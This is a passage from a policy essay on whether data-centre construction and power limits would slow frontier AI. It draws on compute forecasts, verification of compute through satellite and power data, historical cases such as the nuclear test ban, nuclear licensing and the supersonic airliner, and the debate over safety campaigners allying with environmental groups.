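Those delays rest on the assumption that software will keep improving at the same rate even if growth in compute slows. If software improvements come mostly from experiments that need compute, a freeze on power would slow software progress as well as growth in compute.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examined how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress if software progress depends entirely on compute for experiments. They measured AI progress by METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute grew at almost the same rate. On their assumptions, the two growth rates are proportional,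 so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, not on a moratorium. Those projections imply that the company's compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI would become able to do month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

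Under their rule, a freeze on power would cause a much longer delay than the table above shows. Total research compute would grow only as fast as hardware efficiency, since longer runs don't add chips. At 33 to 52% a year, it would double every 20 to 29 months, and so would the time horizon. Progress that takes two years at the old pace would take roughly six to eight years.

Some evidence supports the rule. Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the developers used the same methods with different amounts of compute. A single straight line fitted to the logarithms of time horizon and compute accounted for about 91% of the variation. But the models with the most compute fell somewhat below the line, and two families are a small sample. The test also shows only that compute matters when methods stay the same, not that researchers would stop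 finding better methods without more compute.

Ho's review has evidence on both sides. One experiment compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed about a sixth of the compute to do equally well in small runs of 10^15 operations, and about a twenty-sixth in runs thirty times bigger. So some software improvements help more as compute grows, and would help less during a freeze. But Ho thinks much of the progress comes from better data, and notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

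Companies would probably lose some software progress during a freeze, but not all of it, because their researchers would be competing for chips. The effect is harder to predict if AI systems can speed up software progress by doing the researchers' work. Whitfill and colleagues leave that possibility out of their forecast, and they say the forecast fails if it happens. Amodei thinks it has already begun. If he is right, a limit on building data centres may slow AI less than it would have before.

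The one published estimate of a moratorium's effect is much less formal. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a full year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only "a matter of months". Its author, who wants an international ban on superintelligence, used no model, but reasoned that existing sites would keep running and that companies would spend their money on research, or on power supplies ready for when construction resumed. The arithmetic for a one-year freeze gives a similar delay of three to five months, assuming tenfold software progress and that new chips are allowed.

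When the delay began would depend on whether the law stopped work on half-finished sites. Sanders's bill would stop it at once, and companies would feel the shortage within months. A national law that exempted those sites, as New York's bill did, would let the giant sites due in 2028 open on schedule. If such a law lasted only a year or two, it might have little effect on training runs before the end of the decade.

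### Limits that apply in one place

Most restrictions so far have been local, and distributed training makes local restrictions much easier to avoid. In each training step, computers run a batch of data through the model and calculate how to adjust its internal numbers. A company can divide the batch among several sites, which each calculate an adjustment and then combine their results before the next step.

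Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread across 23 sites from Illinois to Georgia, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare and joined by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable. Each batch would take about five seconds to process. The sites would have to exchange results in under a quarter of a second, which requires a connection with about thirty times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the price of building the data centres. Exchanging results would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

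Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft and Google are now linking gigawatt-scale sites, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Most developers would still prefer one campus, because long links can fail and a company needs permits in every place it builds. A town or utility that refused a 5 GW campus would therefore inconvenience the developer somewhat, but Ostrovsky and the designers of the 23-site run think power limits at single sites are unlikely to deter AI companies. Distributed training still needs the same total power, so it would not get a company around a national halt, except by letting it combine the sites it already has.

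On-site gas turbines gave xAI a quick way around the grid queue in Memphis, but new turbines now take much longer to get. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, cite waits of four to seven years for new turbines, and of more than five years for a grid connection in some regions. They modelled off-grid sites powered by solar panels and batteries, which take an estimated two years to permit and build. The electricity is rarely the cheapest available, but leaving chips idle costs so much that the solar design was cheapest overall in 85% of American locations, or 55% if gas plants arrive faster than expected. A gigawatt of computers running continuously on solar power would need a very large area of land, so the design probably suits deserts better than suburbs.

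Companies can also move, sometimes saving money. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) estimates that putting data centres where power is available, and sending computing work to them, would cut construction costs by 44 to 47%, energy costs by 17 to 20%, and carbon emissions from new data centres by 38%. The estimate leaves out energy security and data security, which governments care about when companies build data centres abroad.

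A state moratorium has little effect on frontier AI unless it covers a frontier site. New York's moratorium covers none of the largest frontier sites. A moratorium in Wisconsin, which the governor-elect supported during the campaign, could matter more, because Microsoft is building the largest planned site there. But most state proposals would let projects already under construction continue.

A national moratorium would cover much more. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China about 15%, according to 2025 data in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). New sites could still go abroad, as many probably did during Singapore's pause. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Data-centre capacity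 in the Middle East is expected to grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. Sanders's ban on exporting chips would block much of this expansion abroad, but Purser objects that it would make other countries adopt American labour and environmental rules that have nothing to do with AI safety.

An American moratorium would not bind China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival country six months behind the leader. If the leader stops completely, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Under a construction halt, American companies would keep improving their models, so a rival would take longer or might never catch up. Gan's numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a halt of a few months would shrink the lead less than opponents fear, while one lasting several years could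 eliminate it.

### A halt, a clean-power condition or a payment rule

The three main remedies in the data-centre debate would have very different effects on frontier AI.

| Remedy | Frontier training | Ordinary use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| National construction halt | Months to years of delay | Shortages and higher prices |
| Clean-power condition | Little delay, possibly faster building | Little change |
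| Data centres pay their own costs | About a month's delay | Price rises too small to notice |

Only the halt directly limits how much compute exists, and companies are counting on much more of it. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's Stargate sites alone to exceed 9 GW by 2029. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) quotes an estimate that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, many of them extending years ahead. A halt would slow frontier AI because it would break plans like these, and companies would fight it hard for the same reason.

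Limits on building or power would not take away the AI services that ordinary users already have. Between late 2025 and late 2026, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much work. Similar efficiency gains could keep increasing capacity without new buildings, but probably more slowly than demand would grow. Developers would have to choose between using compute to serve customers and using it to develop new models, and prices would probably rise.

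A clean-power condition would satisfy many environmental objections without limiting compute. Newkirk and colleagues' results suggest that solar and batteries are often the best choice for a company in a hurry, so in much of the country companies might meet the condition anyway. The condition could also speed up building if governments offered faster reviews to data centres that use clean energy or invest in the grid, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, suggests. A stricter condition could cause real delay, particularly in cloudy or crowded places, if it kept a site from opening until new clean power plants could meet its demand in every hour of the year.

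A payment rule would cost companies much less than they spend on chips. In the earlier example, a utility charges a data centre 20 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 10. A site with 1 GW of computers uses up to about 10 TWh a year, so it would pay up to $1 billion more a year, or $5 billion over five years. Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping the site costs about $38 billion, so the rule would add up to about 13%. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, so it grows by 13% in about a month. The rule would add about six-thousandths of a cent to the cost of each reply from a free chatbot.

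The clean-power condition and the payment rule could both make data centres better neighbours, but neither would give safety researchers much extra time.

### Power as a way to check on AI companies

Limits on power could also help the safety case by making it easier to check whether companies and countries are keeping their promises. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could restrain AI, if they decided they had to, by banning training runs above a set amount of compute and moving all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. Each country would then need to know that its rivals were not hiding chips elsewhere. Barnett, who works at MIRI, suggests satellite images, supply-chain records and analysis of power infrastructure as less intrusive checks than searching military sites.

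A ban on new construction would be one of the easiest limits on AI to verify. Large AI sites are easy to recognise from above by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and, usually, a nearby electrical substation. Epoch AI uses low-resolution images, available about every three days, to see when a developer clears land and puts up buildings. Developers in the United States also have to apply for air-quality permits for backup generators, and the permit documents often list the generators' capacity.

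The method misses a lot, however. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, but the true share could be from 30 to 79%. The database leaves out many sites under 100 MW and is thinner outside the United States, where permits are often harder to find. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. A government with intelligence agencies and legal powers would do better than a small research group, but it would also have difficulty with small sites.

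Limits on power could also affect how long a pause lasts. Gan argues that an agreement to pause AI training gets weaker if companies keep adding compute, because a country that cheated could catch up with the frozen frontier faster. In Gan's example, the rival's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under six after two years of the pause. Both countries would voluntarily keep to the agreement for about 19 months, or about 32 if checking cost half as much. Those figures depend on assumed values, such as compute doubling every six months, but it makes sense that growing compute would weaken a pause. A limit on new power would slow that growth, and cheap satellite checks would reduce the cost of monitoring. A construction halt could therefore make a safety agreement last longer, though it would be a weak safety agreement by itself.

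The main weakness is that a site's power use does not show what it is computing. The same 1 GW campus could train a model with ten times Grok 4's compute in 100 days, or answer roughly 40 billion short chatbot questions a day. Sudden swings in power draw may offer a clue, because Newkirk and colleagues note that training is especially hard on power systems. But the batteries that operators are installing to absorb those swings could also hide a training run. Outsiders often don't know which company is using a site, because developers keep rental deals secret.

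Monitoring power use also detects only very large training runs. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10^25 operations. At the efficiency in Epoch AI's 10 GW example, a run of that size needs only about 2 MW for 100 days, which is far too little to find from space. Better software also reduces the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit and searching for smaller sites. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few of them, so limits on power will do almost nothing to contain a dangerous model once a company has trained it.

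Distributed training could also make large runs harder to spot, since a company could spread one across many ordinary-looking buildings. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate compute, told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that such fears are overstated, because only about a dozen companies own the sites. A regulator could ask those companies what they are doing instead of trying to find every building. This works if the companies obey the law, but less well if a government wants to hide a project.

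Barnett proposes using power-use data and satellite images to find undeclared sites, and monitoring equipment on the chips to check what declared sites are doing. That equipment needs more development before it could resist tampering by a government. Until then, inspectors who wanted certainty might have to ask a country to disconnect its chips from the electricity supply, which would also stop ordinary use of AI on those chips.

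## What happened when other technologies were restrained on environmental grounds?

Many people wanted a nuclear test ban to slow the arms race, but the 1963 treaty banned only the tests that scattered radioactive fallout, because governments disagreed over inspectors. Over the next decade, environmental arguments also helped restrain American nuclear power and a planned American supersonic airliner, after other objections had mostly failed. The people who first asked for restraint got everything they wanted only in the case of the airliner.

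### Nuclear tests moved underground

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The next month India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, became the first statesman to call for a halt to nuclear testing, according to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*.

Supporters of a ban on all nuclear tests hoped to curb the American-Soviet arms race and keep other countries from getting the bomb, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories replied that America needed tests to stay ahead.

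Fallout turned nuclear testing from an argument among strategists into a public cause. Scientists found radioactive deposits in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency behind the American weapons programme, denied that testing harmed health, although its own studies had raised doubts about contaminated food. A 2001 government study supported the public's concern, tentatively concluding that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

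The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons from late 1958 while they negotiated. They rushed through 116 tests that year before the pause began. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. There were 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

The negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests failed mainly over verification. Instruments could detect a test in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, at first about 20 times a year and later perhaps as few as five. The Soviets would accept two or three visits a year. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and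 under water avoided the problem, and the American, British and Soviet governments signed one on 5 August 1963.

The United States and the Soviet Union had reasons besides fallout to sign the partial test ban. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was about to test its first bomb. But public fear of fallout made a partial ban worth having even though it didn't limit the arms race. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, 34 American senators urged Kennedy in May 1963 to propose such a ban, and to stop atmospheric and underwater tests even if the Soviets refused.

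The yearly figures in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) give these totals for the three countries that signed:

| Period | Atmospheric and underwater tests | Underground tests | Tests per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1963 | 457 | 136 | 31 |
| 1964–1992 | 0 | 1,199 | 41 |

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended its signatories' atmospheric tests, the kind people feared, but they went on to test more often than before. The Americans gave up little, because 57 of their 96 tests in 1962 were already underground. The Soviets had to change more, because 78 of their 79 tests that year were in the atmosphere. They carried out only nine underground tests in 1964 and did not exceed 20 a year until 1971. The treaty may therefore have slowed Soviet testing for a while, though 1962 was an exceptional year.

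Even the fallout did not stop completely. France and China refused to sign the test ban treaty and carried out 69 more atmospheric tests between them, the last in 1980. Underground tests sometimes leaked too. In December 1970 an American test called Baneberry sent up a cloud of radioactive dust 8,000 feet high (pictured in the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*, 2013).

The arms race that had worried the first campaigners continued. The United Nations puts the world's stock of nuclear weapons at about 37,000 in 1965 and over 60,000 in the late 1980s. The Nuclear Museum quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers but helped slow the spread of weapons, because underground tests cost much more. Burr and Montford are harsher, and argue that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

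Governments did not agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests until 1996, and that ban is still not in force. The partial treaty may have delayed it by calming the public. But negotiators had already failed to get a complete ban when alarm about fallout was at its height, so it is not clear that campaigners gave up anything they could have won.

### How nuclear power became an environmental issue

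The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962* traces the first widespread protests against proposed reactors to the fallout debate. In 1963 and 1964, New Yorkers opposed a reactor planned for Ravenswood, in the middle of the city, and Californians opposed one planned for Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault. The protesters feared accidents and radiation, and they distrusted the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The utilities dropped both plans.

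These victories did not slow the nuclear industry. American utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, partly because reactors spared them the cost of cleaning up coal smoke. Many conservationists cautiously welcomed nuclear power because it avoided that smoke.

The commission's historians think a quarrel over warm water did a lot to change that. Reactors returned cooling water to rivers and lakes 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit hotter than they took it, which could harm fish. The AEC refused to act, saying the law let it regulate only radiation. Utilities eventually found cooling towers cheaper than lawsuits and delays, and by 1971 most new plants on inland waters had cooling systems. The remedy worked, but by the time it came, after years of refusal, many environmentalists had become firm opponents of nuclear power. This is an exception to the pattern in polls on data centres, where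 a promise of clean power wins over many opponents.

### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission interpreted this duty as narrowly as it could in its rules. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant, under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged the rules in court.

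Environmental groups won *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* in the D.C. Circuit on 23 July 1971. The judges found four faults in the rules of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Its hearing boards could ignore environmental evidence unless someone at the hearing raised it. In hearings announced before March 1971, nobody could raise any environmental issue except radiation. The boards had to accept other agencies' findings that a plant met their standards. And the AEC would not review the environmental effects of plants already under construction until they applied to operate.

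The National Environmental Policy Act required an environmental statement to "accompany" each proposal through the agency's review, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took to mean little more than putting the statement in the file. The judges said this "makes a mockery of the Act". They required the AEC to study the harm, consider alternatives and balance the costs against the benefits, but it could then still approve the plant. Calvert Cliffs, the plant in the case, eventually got its licence.

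James Schlesinger, whom President Nixon had just put in charge of the AEC, decided with his colleagues not to appeal. According to Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, licensing then stopped for 18 months while the AEC rewrote its procedures. Benson also calculated how long the AEC and its successor took, on average, to review applications for construction permits:

| Application for a construction permit | Average review |
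|---|---|
| Permit issued before the ruling | 14 months |
| Under review when the ruling came | 40 months |
| Submitted after the ruling | 33 months |

These figures exaggerate the effect of the ruling. Slow applications were more likely than quick ones to still be under review in July 1971, so the middle group's average review time would have been high even without the ruling. Reviews had also lengthened from about 12 months in 1965 to more than 18 in 1970, because the AEC's caseload had grown by about 600% and its regulatory staff by only 50%. Reviews of operating licences, the second permit each reactor needed, kept getting longer through the 1970s, long after officials had learned to write environmental statements.

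An earlier study by the economist Linda Cohen, which Benson summarises, compared applications for reactor permits submitted in the same year. Reviews took about 6 months longer when opponents raised the environmental law at the hearing, and about 11 months longer when they raised the risk of accidents. Opponents seldom won outright, as hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 objections about substance. Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from regulators' own uncertainty about whether reactors were safe. The regulators had good reason to be uncertain, because in tests in 1970 and 1971 most of the emergency cooling water for a small model reactor drained out through a broken pipe without reaching the core.

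Calvert Cliffs made reactors harder to license on environmental grounds, but the safety questions took up more of the time.

### Regulation, demand and finance

By the 1980s no American utility was proposing new nuclear reactors, and many had abandoned half-built ones. Historians and economists still disagree about how much regulation contributed to the industry's decline. Nivola (2004) wrote in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Energy in the United States* that the common belief was that the causes were more political than economic.

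The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* criticises anti-nuclear activists, who it says challenged 73% of the licence applications filed between 1970 and 1972. American Affairs cites Magali Delmas and Bruce Heiman, who compared the United States with France and blamed America's divided government and open courts for unsettling investors. Construction times for American reactors grew from about three years to thirteen.

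Delay is expensive because utilities build with borrowed money. A utility that borrowed $1 billion at 10% interest would owe $1.3 billion after three years and $3.5 billion after thirteen. In practice utilities borrow in stages, so the difference is smaller, but a long delay can still cost as much as the concrete and steel.

Economic explanations for the cancelled nuclear reactors start with the industry's own mistakes. General Electric and Westinghouse sold their first large reactors at fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them, so nuclear power had never been as cheap as it looked. Utilities then ordered reactors of 800 to 1,100 MW when nobody had run one larger than about 200 MW. Benson also attributes the later cancellations to high interest rates and lower forecasts of electricity demand. Terry Lodge, a lawyer who campaigned against nuclear power, thought it "collapsed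 under its own weight" and compared the campaigners to gnats around a giant's head.

Heritage dislikes the regulation it blames, but Lodge had no obvious reason to play down his own side's part. These causes also made one another worse. High interest rates increased the cost of each month of delay, and falling demand meant that a late reactor might open when nobody needed its power. Any estimate of regulation's separate share is therefore doubtful, and Benson does not claim to have proved causation.

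Benson tested whether the scrutiny made reactors safer. After allowing for each reactor's age and design, and for economic and political conditions, he found that a 1% longer review for an operating licence was associated with 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents per month. If the relationship is causal, the scrutiny partly achieved what people who feared accidents wanted, although it did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It did less for people who wanted cleaner air, because the usual alternative to a reactor was a coal plant.

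### How the image and the decision-makers changed together

The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones (1991) use nuclear power as the leading example of their theory in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their 1993 book. They followed eight issues through the twentieth century, including pesticides, smoking and air transport, and found long periods of slow change broken by short bursts of rapid change.

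New technologies often arrive in a wave of enthusiasm. In the 1950s, Americans heard that atomic electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Officials and companies who share the enthusiasm set up institutions that protect the technology, and outsiders have little reason to interfere. For nuclear power, these institutions were the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and a joint committee of Congress that was friendly to the industry.

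Critics then spread a different image and look for another body willing to act on it, such as a court, a state government or another committee of Congress. Each new body's decisions bring more attention and criticism, which draw in still more bodies. Hudson's *Subsystem collapse* quotes an article in which Baumgartner and Jones use that term for the point at which interests unfriendly to the industry can break into the process. Calvert Cliffs was part of such a collapse, because it turned a question the AEC had considered outside its job into a duty that judges would enforce. Congress abolished the AEC a few years later, gave its regulatory work to a new agency, and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

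Since 2025, support for data centres has fallen while towns, governors and Congress have all taken up the issue. This looks like the early stages of this process. But Baumgartner and Jones also think that different bodies respond to different images of an issue, and that public attention usually settles on one image at a time. Planning boards and utility regulators respond to noise, water and prices. If they become the main venues for disputes over AI, the theory gives no reason to expect AI's other dangers to get more attention there. The theory is better at explaining a collapse afterwards than at predicting one, because it offers no way to tell which image will catch on or when.

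### The supersonic airliner

In 1963 Kennedy committed the federal government to developing a supersonic airliner, largely because Britain and France were already building one, Concorde. The first serious objection was economic. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy used, found "no economic justification" for the project, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), but the government went ahead.

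Opponents outside government cared more about noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion, or sonic boom, across a strip tens of miles wide along its whole route. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance by exposing 300,000 people in Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 complained, and at the end only 73% of those polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. Boeing's planned supersonic airliner would have made stronger booms than those in the test, because its design had grown to more than twice the weight Kennedy proposed.

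The campaign's central figure was William Shurcliff, who worked at a Harvard–MIT physics laboratory. Starting in 1967, he ran the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom from his home. The league had about 4,000 members and published maps of the places where people would hear the booms.

In 1969 two reviews that Nixon had commissioned came out strongly against the supersonic airliner, and one recommended ending the project. Nixon continued it but promised that the airliner would not fly faster than sound over the United States. This addressed the objection to sonic booms, but opposition still grew, and some people did not believe him. The promise also weakened the commercial case, because many of the FAA's market forecasts assumed that the airliner could fly at full speed over land. If it were confined to ocean routes, it would have fewer flights on which to earn back its cost.

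The physicist Richard Garwin, who had led one of Nixon's reviews, told Congress that the airliner would be as noisy at take-off as 50 jumbo jets. In May 1970 Russell Train, Nixon's environmental adviser, testified that 500 supersonic aircraft could raise the amount of water in the upper atmosphere by as much as 50 to 100%, warming the ground and destroying some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Later research suggested that he had worried too much about water vapour and too little about nitrogen oxides.

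Economists objected to the cost of the American supersonic airliner. Fifteen prominent ones, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, published statements against it. Another, George Eads, drew a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes for it than they would receive in contracts.

Congress easily approved funding for the U.S. supersonic project in 1969. In 1970, an election year, the House passed it by only 176 to 172, and in December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. The House voted against it in March 1971, by 215 to 204 on the recorded vote, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*. An attempt to revive the project failed in the Senate that May.

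Historians differ on which argument was decisive. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, considers the sonic boom the key to the opponents' victory. *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money, and HistoryNet reports that the last Senate debate was mostly about economics. These accounts are compatible, because the financial case against the supersonic airliner had been available since 1963 and had changed few votes. The boom gave people a reason to care, and once legislators felt public pressure, the cost gave them a respectable reason to change sides.

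The opponents of the sonic boom got what they wanted, since the American supersonic airliner was never built and the US government later banned commercial supersonic flight over land. Britain and France still built Concorde, but airlines bought very few, so the foreign competition that Kennedy and Nixon feared never amounted to much.

### Where the comparison with data centres fails

The American supersonic airliner depended on public money that Congress had to keep approving, so its opponents could stop it by winning one funding vote. Technology companies build data centres with their own and their investors' money, so opponents need a new law to restrain them.

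Nuclear reactors needed a licence from the federal agency responsible for their safety. When the environmental law made licensing slower and more open, opponents could use the hearings to ask whether a reactor might melt down, and questions about accidents caused longer delays than the environmental law did. No American agency licenses data centres for the safety of the AI inside them, so an environmental review doesn't give opponents the same chance to challenge the AI's safety. December's permitting law narrowed those reviews, which also makes it harder for opponents to win another ruling like Calvert Cliffs.

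Reactors and the supersonic airliner were in commercial trouble before environmental opposition peaked. Few airlines would have wanted a plane that burned about twice as much fuel per seat as a jumbo jet, and utilities could use coal instead of uranium. AI companies, by contrast, have fast-growing revenue, and power is a small part of their costs. They can also build in another state, which a utility serving its own region could not easily do. Environmental pressure may work much better against a technology whose finances are already weak, but two cases are too few to show this.

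Nuclear testing is the closest match in one respect, because governments could remove the fallout without ending the tests, just as a company can clean up a data centre's power supply and keep training models. But the politics were quite different. Fallout drifted across borders, and the three governments that signed the treaty were carrying out nearly all of the world's tests, so each had a reason to bind the others. China has no such reason to sign a treaty over electricity bills in Virginia.

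## Should people who fear AI catastrophe use the environmental argument?

Most people who want to stop data centres are not thinking about AI catastrophe, but a national ban on building them would slow frontier AI anyway. Safety campaigners therefore have to decide whether to join the campaign against data centres, and what to say if they do. They disagree mostly about facts, such as whether that campaign could win a ban wide enough to slow frontier AI. They also disagree about whether joining would be honest, because some think the popular claims about data centres' water and electricity use are wrong.

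### What environmental groups want

In 2025 Food & Water Watch became the first national organisation in the United States to call for a total moratorium on new AI data centres, according to Truthout's *Sanders and AOC Introduce Bill to Pause New AI Data Centers Nationwide* (2026). That December, its *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) announced a letter asking Congress for a halt until "adequate regulations" could protect people's health and surroundings. Senator Bernie Sanders was the first lawmaker to back the demand, according to his office's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that more than 520 organisations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, had signed a second letter by June 2026.

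Wenonah Hauter, who runs Food & Water Watch, called the industry an "existential threat" when she announced the first letter. She meant a threat to communities facing higher bills and pollution, not to humanity. Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) lists energy, fossil fuels, bills, water and the danger of an investment bubble as the main harms. AI itself appears only under "other harms", which include deepfakes and chatbots that endanger children but not losing control of AI.

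Some climate campaigners have nevertheless started to talk about pausing AI itself as well as data-centre construction. Dream.Org, a social justice group, titled its petition for Sanders's bill *Congress: Pause AI Until Climate & Communities are Considered*. The organisers of the *Unplug AI Week of Action* in New York in September 2026 wanted to pause AI "while we evaluate how to use it for good", citing job losses, disinformation and climate change. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Data Crunch* opens by quoting António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who named runaway climate change and unguarded AI development together as existential threats, before its overview turns to emissions.

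Other environmentalists want cleaner data centres, not fewer. NRDC, one of America's largest environmental groups, recommends clean energy as the cheapest and quickest way to meet the new demand in *U.N. Secretary-General Sounds Alarms on Global Data Center Impacts*. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, the climate writer Bill McKibben argued that solar would be the obvious way to power huge networks of AI data centres if the country really had to build them.

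### What safety groups want

PauseAI, an international network of volunteers, wants governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide until companies can do it safely and under democratic control. PauseAI says in its FAQ that the halt would apply only to the largest general-purpose systems and that almost all existing AI would stay legal. A ban on building data centres fits that aim badly, because it would also block new sites that only run existing models.

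PauseAI still looks for allies among environmentalists. Its *Environmental impact of AI* urges supporters to talk with climate activists and organise "a shared protest at an AI data center". In its statement of values, PauseAI welcomes people who worry about different dangers as long as they want the same pause. It also rules out party politics and promises not to "sugarcoat" its message.

National chapters apply these principles differently. A director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the LessWrong post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, estimated that about half of its recruits care much less about extinction than about other grievances. When politicians or journalists raise data centres, the chapter tries to stick to facts and bring the conversation back to extinction. In February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI's existing harms,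 organised a march of about 300 people past technology companies' London offices. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes the march as a success for two camps that had historically opposed each other, but warns of strong short-term incentives to water down the demand for a pause.

Individual writers have taken stronger positions on both sides. Matthew McRedmond argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, that working through climate policy might succeed where direct arguments about AI had failed. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on LessWrong, proposes an alliance with opponents of data centres, although its author does not think a moratorium is good policy. Andy Masley, who fears advanced AI but has spent much of the past two years correcting claims about data centres, wrote the fullest case against this approach. He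 thinks the backlash "doesn't seem likely to be useful for safety on its own".

### Testing the case for an alliance

An alliance would give safety campaigners many more supporters, some of whom have already stopped data centres from being built. Citizens Action Coalition and local residents have stopped at least a dozen proposed data centres in Indiana, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026), and groups in North Carolina have helped to pass at least 17 local moratoriums. Truthout cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Safety campaigners have no comparable record, and nobody can refuse a company permission to train a model the way a planning board can refuse a permit for a data centre.

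The argument that these victories would reduce the risk of catastrophe has several steps. Nearly all of them are empirical.

| Step | Kind of claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slower frontier AI makes a catastrophe less likely | Empirical, but hard to test | Amodei and others think researchers could use the time well |
| The extra safety is worth delaying AI's benefits | Value judgement | Depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is |
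| A halt on building would slow frontier AI | Empirical | Strong for a national halt, weak for local ones |
| The campaign can win a national halt | Empirical | Weak, at least before 2029 |
| Someone uses the delay to make AI safer | Empirical | Uncertain, since most proposed halts do not require it |

The argument is weakest at the fourth step. Masley points out that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and that companies usually respond to local opposition by building somewhere else. He cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours. That may be too low, since the arithmetic for a one-year national freeze gave a delay of three to five months, and one-fiftieth of that is two or three days. Either way, a typical state ban would barely slow AI progress, though a ban in a state with a frontier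 campus could matter more.

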